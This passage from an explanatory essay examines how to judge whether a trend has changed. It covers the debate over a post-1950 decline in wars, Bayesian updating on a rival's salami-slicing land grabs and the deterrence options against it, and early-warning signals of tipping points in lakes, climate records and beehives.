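$$\Pr(Z\le z)=\left[\frac{\{(z-1000)/\mu\}^{\theta}}{1+\{(z-1000)/\mu\}^{\theta}}\right]^{\alpha}$$

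The 1,000 is the minimum for inclusion in the list. For very large wars the formula behaves like a power law, and θ controls how heavy the tail is. The parameters μ and α (not Richardson's α) let the formula fit smaller wars as well. The researchers let these values change at an unknown date and looked for the date that fitted best.

Their best estimate is 1950, the start of the Korean War. Nygård told Science Norway that wars after Korea had killed a quarter as many people as wars before it. The date of this drop is much less certain than the drop itself. PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* reported an earlier analysis by the group that pointed to the Vietnam War, and *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) still lists 1939 and 1965 as likely alternatives.

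The method also assumes that a change happened. Cunen (2018) warns in *Wars and Whales* that it will produce a date even for a series with no change, and recommends checking the size of the change as well. The group did this by finding the size that three-quarters of wars stay below and comparing it before and after the break. They found a significant fall. Cunen describes the result as a way of generating hypotheses.

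Fagan and colleagues avoided the assumption by allowing any number of breaks, including none. They first tried the available methods on simulated power-law data with a single known break. Most failed, and many reported more than ten false breaks because they counted ordinary large values as breaks. The researchers then combined the two best versions and trusted only the breaks that both found. In the real data, the clearest breaks came around 1910 and 1950, with possible ones in the 1830s and 1994. On this reading, the world wars were an unusually violent interruption, and 1945 did not mark the end of a long-standing level of violence.

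Bear Braumoeller, an American political scientist, agreed with Clauset in his 2019 book *Only the Dead*. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel report in *After the Hemoclysm* that he fitted one power law to wars up to the Second World War and another to later wars, and could not reject the hypothesis that both had the same slope. He interpreted this as continuity. But a test on a few dozen wars can easily miss a real difference, so a failure to reject is weak evidence that the slopes are equal.

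### Which wars count

Some of the disagreement comes from researchers using different lists of wars. The Correlates of War list includes a nineteenth-century war between states only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was. Spagat and colleagues used a newer database, Project Mars, which has 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 and doesn't require the combatants to be states.

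Before 1951, these wars began at a rate of about 1.34 a year. At that rate, 82 would have begun between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, a number that low would occur by chance less than one time in 10,000. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this, because earlier studies had already singled out 1950 using many of the same wars.

The decline is much less clear among the largest wars. By the database's low estimates, ten wars before 1951 killed more than 100,000 soldiers in action. At the same rate, about four more would have begun by 2011, and four did. But if wars of every size had become 40% less frequent, we would expect 2.4 such wars, and chance would still produce four or more nearly a quarter of the time. So the database gives strong evidence that conventional wars became less frequent, but almost none about whether the deadliest ones did. Clauset's tests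 concentrate on the large wars, which helps explain why he found no clear change.

Adjusting for population makes the decline look stronger. Spagat and colleagues favour reporting deaths per 100,000 people alongside the raw totals, because the rate approximates a random person's risk of dying in battle. Clauset objects that dividing by world population implies we should expect a deadlier war in Yemen if Canada's population grows. Population has also grown so much that the adjusted figures would nearly always show a decline, even if wars had stayed the same absolute size.

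### What Ukraine adds

In a heavy-tailed series, a quiet period or a single large event is weak evidence that the odds of large events have changed. For example, a budget with a one-in-ten chance of a large shift each year has a 35% chance of going a whole decade without one, and a shift after such a decade doesn't show that the odds have changed.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows how little one war can tell us about whether large wars between states have become rarer. In Clauset's data, a large war began every 12.8 years on average after 1940, compared with every 7.5 years over the whole period. If none had begun from 2004 to 2025, that record would have been about 3.3 times as likely at the slower rate as at the faster one. If the war in Ukraine is the only one that began in those years, the record is still about twice as likely at the slower rate.

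Counts of smaller conflicts have risen more clearly. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which counts conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths a year, recorded 61 involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its series began in 1946. Whether that makes a very large war more likely depends on whether small and large wars have the same causes. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* notes that Richardson's single power law implies they do. The Project Mars data can't confirm this because they include too few of the largest wars to show whether those became rarer along with the rest.

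## Judging a case while it is still unfolding

Clauset and his critics had nearly two centuries of wars to work with and still disagreed about whether large ones had become rarer. Governments and forecasters often have to make a judgement after one or two surprising events. They will sometimes be wrong, but they can at least avoid inventing an explanation for each event after it happens. One way to do this has four steps:

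1. Choose the measure and the scale, and define what will count as an event.
2. Write down what a steady trend, a jump and a bend each predict for the next two or three readings.
3. Give each explanation a probability, using base rates and known mechanisms.
4. Update the probabilities after every reading, and score the forecasts.

In the earlier series 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, the last reading could be a random error, a jump or a bend. By AI Impacts' count, a trend has only about a 0.1% chance of a large, clear jump in any year, so a forecaster needs a good reason to predict one. Small surprises are more often noise. Most trends that jumped also changed their rate, so a bend deserves at least as much weight as a jump. A competing technology close to a threshold would be a reason to raise the probability of a jump.

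Suppose the forecaster settles on 50% for a steady trend, 20% for a jump and 30% for a bend. The typical random error, σ, is one unit, and the next two readings are 17 and 18. After each reading, the forecaster multiplies each probability by

$$e^{-(\text{reading}-\text{prediction})^2/2\sigma^2}$$

and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| | Predictions for years 6 and 7 | Probability after year 5 | After a reading of 17 | After a reading of 18 |
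|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 15, 16 | 50% | 14% | 3% |
| Jump | 16, 17 | 20% | 25% | 28% |
| Bend | 17, 19 | 30% | 61% | 69% |

The reading of 18 nearly rules out a steady trend. It is equally far from the predictions for a bend and a jump, so the bend remains about two and a half times as likely as the jump. A reading of 30 would fit none of the three predictions, but the three probabilities would still add up to 100%, which is a reason to reserve a few per cent for "something else".

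The Brier score is a common way to score a forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The forecasts should be about things people will observe, such as whether the next reading will exceed 18, because people may never find out which explanation was right.

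### Is the rival slicing?

A government whose neighbour has just seized a few villages can use the same method. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that the neighbour is slicing and a 70% chance that its aims are limited. It expects a slicer to make another grab within two years with probability 0.8, and a state with limited aims to do so with probability 0.2. The overall chance of a second grab is then 38%. If one comes, the belief that the neighbour is slicing rises to

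$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2}\approx63\%$$

and a third grab in the following two years raises it to about 87%. If the first two years had been quiet, it would have fallen to about 10%.

These results depend on the assumed probabilities. If ambitious officers often seize land to advance their careers, as Altman and Lee suggest, a state without a campaign might still make another grab half the time. The belief then rises only to 41% after the second grab and 52% after the third. The method also treats each grab as separate evidence. But three seizures in one week may come from a single decision, and a government that counted them separately would become far too confident.

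A slicer can take advantage of this by slowing down. If it makes one grab every four years, quiet two-year periods alternate with active ones, and each quiet period exactly cancels the evidence from a grab. After 20 years and five more grabs, the government still puts the chance of slicing at 30%. If the government had allowed for a patient slicer, one that makes a grab in only half of all two-year periods, the same record would have raised its estimate to 80%.

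Pretexts have a similar effect, because they also give a state with limited aims a reason to act. If an attack on the neighbour's citizens would lead such a state to seize land with probability 0.6, a second grab raises the belief only from 30% to 36%. The government should then ask who caused the attack. Madison justified annexing part of West Florida by pointing to a rebellion that his own agent had encouraged. According to *Salami Tactics*, separatist attacks in 2008 provoked Georgia's president into the assault that Putin used as his pretext for war.

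Greater certainty can come too late. In the earlier example of ten slices, fighting is worthwhile for the rival only if it expects to lose more than five further slices. Nine remain after the first grab, so the rival must be more than 56% sure that the other side wants them all.

| Grab | Slices left | Belief needed to fight | Belief if a limited state repeats with probability 0.2 | Belief if it repeats with probability 0.5 |
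|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 56% | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 8 | 62.5% | 63.2% | 41% |
| Third | 7 | 71% | 87% | 52% |
| Fourth | 6 | 83% | 96% | 64% |
| Fifth | 5 | Never enough | 99% | 74% |

With the original probabilities, the government has just enough reason to fight after the second grab, but with the less informative ones, its belief never becomes strong enough to justify fighting.

### Limits, penalties and garrisons

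A rule that treats each event separately does not stop salami-slicing. If a government promises to retaliate against any seizure of more than five square kilometres, its rival can take 100 square kilometres in 25 seizures of four each without triggering retaliation.

A cumulative limit counts all losses from a fixed date. If the limit is 20 square kilometres and each slice is four, the sixth slice would trigger retaliation. But the rival can take the first 20 square kilometres without retaliation. The slice that crosses the limit is also as small as the others, so the government will be tempted to let it go unless it has made backing down damaging to itself, for example by signing a treaty. Schelling's objection to numerical limits applies too, since nothing makes 20 a more natural stopping point than 24.

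Cumulative limits can also raise false alarms, because honest errors add up. If careless patrols shift a border by one square kilometre a year, they will cross a 20-square-kilometre limit in the 21st year. Counting only the last five years would avoid this, but it would let a slicer take four square kilometres a year forever.

If smaller penalties are automatic, a government doesn't have to decide each time whether a few villages justify a crisis. Suppose each slice brings the aggressor a net gain of 9. A penalty of 5 still leaves a gain of 4, so the slicing continues. A penalty of 10 makes every slice a loss, including the later ones that gave the aggressor a reason to take the first. But the right size is hard to judge in advance, and even costly sanctions did not make Russia give up Crimea.

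Penalties such as sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, and if they are automatic, its government can't overlook a genuine mistake. If the government penalizes states when it sees a 30% chance that they are slicing, seven in ten penalties would fall on states that weren't. That error rate is tolerable for a trade restriction that the government can lift later, especially as those states did take the land, but much less tolerable for an air strike.

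Maass's recommendations correspond to his five conditions for slicing. He advises governments to prepare less drastic ways to retaliate, such as sanctions, cyber operations or seizing something unrelated that the aggressor values. They should detect seizures quickly and fortify key places, so that an aggressor can't make its gains irreversible before anyone reacts. They should also make the seizure itself more dangerous for the aggressor, as NATO may have done with the battalions it decided in 2016 to send to Poland and the Baltic states. They should maintain agreement at home about which losses matter, and signal clearly that they will hold a state responsible for the groups it sponsors. He prefers these preparations to threats of war after a seizure, because the preparations leave the aggressor to decide whether to escalate.

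Some evidence supports stationing troops in advance. In *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, an interview with a US Army officer, Colas (2022) cites Altman's finding that most land grabs since 1990 were in places without a garrison. Colas adds that a vigorous military response during a seizure is often enough to defeat it. But governments tend to put troops on land they value, as Colas acknowledges, so the garrisons may not be what kept aggressors away.

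Garrisons cost money every year, even if nobody was planning an attack, and slicers usually choose places that the defender cares little about. Maass accepts that the defender may not want to pay. He also gives reasons why rivals overestimate each other's ambitions, including the strain of a crisis and a tendency to attribute an enemy's actions to hostility rather than circumstances. A government that makes this mistake will start out too suspicious of its rival, which may see the new garrison as preparation for a land grab.

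### Looking outside the series

A government facing a salami-slicing campaign gets new evidence with each slice. Before a jump, however, a forecaster has to look at inputs, such as spending, and at secondary measures nearing a threshold, as aircraft range was before the first nonstop transatlantic flight in 1919.

Suppose a new kind of vehicle has a range of 400 miles, needs 1,600 to compete on some route, and doubles its range every three years. The two doublings it needs will take six years. If the doubling time could be anywhere from two to five years, the vehicle will be able to compete in four to ten years. Its speed on shorter trips already indicates roughly how large the jump will be. The range may also stall at 1,000 miles, so the forecaster should keep some probability for no jump.

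Missing information can also be a warning, as it was for Flyorov when articles about fission stopped appearing. Such a gap is weak evidence by itself, because scientists also stop publishing on a subject when they lose interest in it.

### Critical slowing down

Fluctuations in some systems may warn of a sudden change. In many shallow lakes, water plants keep the water clear, and clear water lets in the light that the plants need. Nutrients washing into the lake gradually weaken this balance. The water may look much the same for years and then suddenly turn murky when the plants can no longer sustain themselves. As the lake approaches this tipping point, it should recover more slowly from small disturbances, an effect researchers call critical slowing down.

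If *x* is the lake's distance from its normal state, a simple model is

$$x_{t+1}=\phi\,x_t+n_t$$

where *n* is a random disturbance and φ the share of the old disturbance that remains one period later. With φ = 0.5, half of a disturbance is gone after one period. With φ = 0.9, that takes almost seven periods, and at the tipping point φ reaches 1 and disturbances no longer fade. Slower recovery should therefore show up in two statistics. The correlation between neighbouring readings, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, equals φ. The variance equals the variance of *n* divided by 1 − φ², so it is about four times as large at 0.9 as at 0.5.

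Researchers usually calculate both statistics over a moving window and use Kendall's τ to measure whether they are rising. Kendall's τ is the share of all pairs of values in which the later one is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. A τ of 1 means the statistic rose at every step, and 0 means it had no overall trend.

*Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues, 2008) found rising autocorrelation before all eight of the ancient climate shifts it examined. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) provides stronger evidence from an experiment. Researchers gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing, but after it had begun to reorganise.

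### Collapses chosen in hindsight

In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings objected to testing the method on past collapses. They compared such tests to a criminal case in California, where an expert witness had calculated that a random person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The lower court treated this as the chance that the defendant was innocent. But in a city of millions, several innocent people might match.

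One study simulated 1,000 animal populations in unchanging conditions, so none was approaching a tipping point, but 266 died out by chance. Before these collapses, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more than in the simulations as a whole. A population that dies out by chance usually does so through a quick run of losses, and a run of changes in one direction raises both statistics. A collection of famous collapses could therefore seem to confirm that rising variance and autocorrelation warn of a tipping point, even if every one of them happened by chance.

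Another ecologist, John Drake, suggested using this pattern to forecast chance collapses. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, replied that the pattern precedes any unusually large fluctuation, even in a system that cannot collapse because it has only one stable state. A controlled experiment like the one on the lake avoids this problem because the researchers choose which system to disturb before they know the outcome.

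*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) measured how many false alarms early-warning methods give. The study fitted two models to each of three data sets, one model of a stable system and one of a system moving steadily towards a tipping point. It then simulated 500 series from each model and checked whether rising variance could distinguish the two groups. It also tried directly comparing how well the two models explained each series.

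| Data | Readings | Crashes caught with 5% false alarms (variance / model comparison) | False alarms when catching 90% of crashes (variance / model comparison) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% / 61% | 49% / 55% |
| Water fleas in a tank | 16 | 5% / 34% | 81% / 35% |
| Antarctic ice core | 121 | 5% / 100% | 93% / 0% |

Rising variance was barely better than chance on the two real data sets. Comparing the models worked better in most cases, but these are best-case results because the test series came from the same models the method compares.

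As with Ho and colleagues' alarm for faster AI progress, the chance that an alarm is correct depends on how likely the change was beforehand. If one lake in twenty is about to tip, and the alarm goes off for 25% of those lakes and 5% of the others, only about one alarm in five will be correct.

### Transitions without warning

Boettiger and Hastings also describe three kinds of transition that this method can't predict. An outside shock or a chance fluctuation may push a system past its limit, or conditions may change too quickly for a trend to appear. The method can also give false alarms. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show warning signals but have no tipping point.

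The method doesn't apply to most jumps in technology. According to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, the signals are designed for cases where a slowly changing condition makes a system less stable. Records for explosive power or superconducting temperature don't return to a normal level after a disturbance, so nobody could have measured a slower recovery before the atomic bomb or YBCO.

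*Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that even in systems with tipping points, warning signals may appear only very close to the transition if several variables interact. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) warns that researchers can choose measures, filters and thresholds that identify past tipping points accurately but fail on future ones. This is another reason to choose the measure in advance.

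### Ten beehives

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on ten beehives in northern Italy. Five had heavy mite infestations and eventually collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. Sensors recorded each hive's internal temperature every 20 minutes.

The researchers scored each indicator by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen collapsing hive as more at risk than a randomly chosen surviving one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Rising variance scored 0.53 and rising autocorrelation 0.38. A fall in average temperature did best, at 0.66, but even that result is uncertain because five hives in each group give only 25 pairs to compare. When the researchers set an alarm at the fall in temperature that best separated the two groups, it eventually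 went off in all ten hives.

Their models of bee colonies do predict critical slowing down, so the theory wasn't necessarily wrong. But in simulations the signals took about 1,600 days of data to become statistically significant, and a single year of data never produced a lasting signal, however often the researchers took readings. Hive temperature was also a poor substitute for counting bees, because bees regulate it and it sometimes stayed steady while the colony shrank.

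Proverbio and colleagues still think an imperfect warning a month early could help beekeepers take preventive action. The warning is useful only if that action is cheap enough. If one alarm in five is real and treatment always works, treating a hive after every alarm pays off as long as each treatment costs less than a fifth of what the colony is worth.
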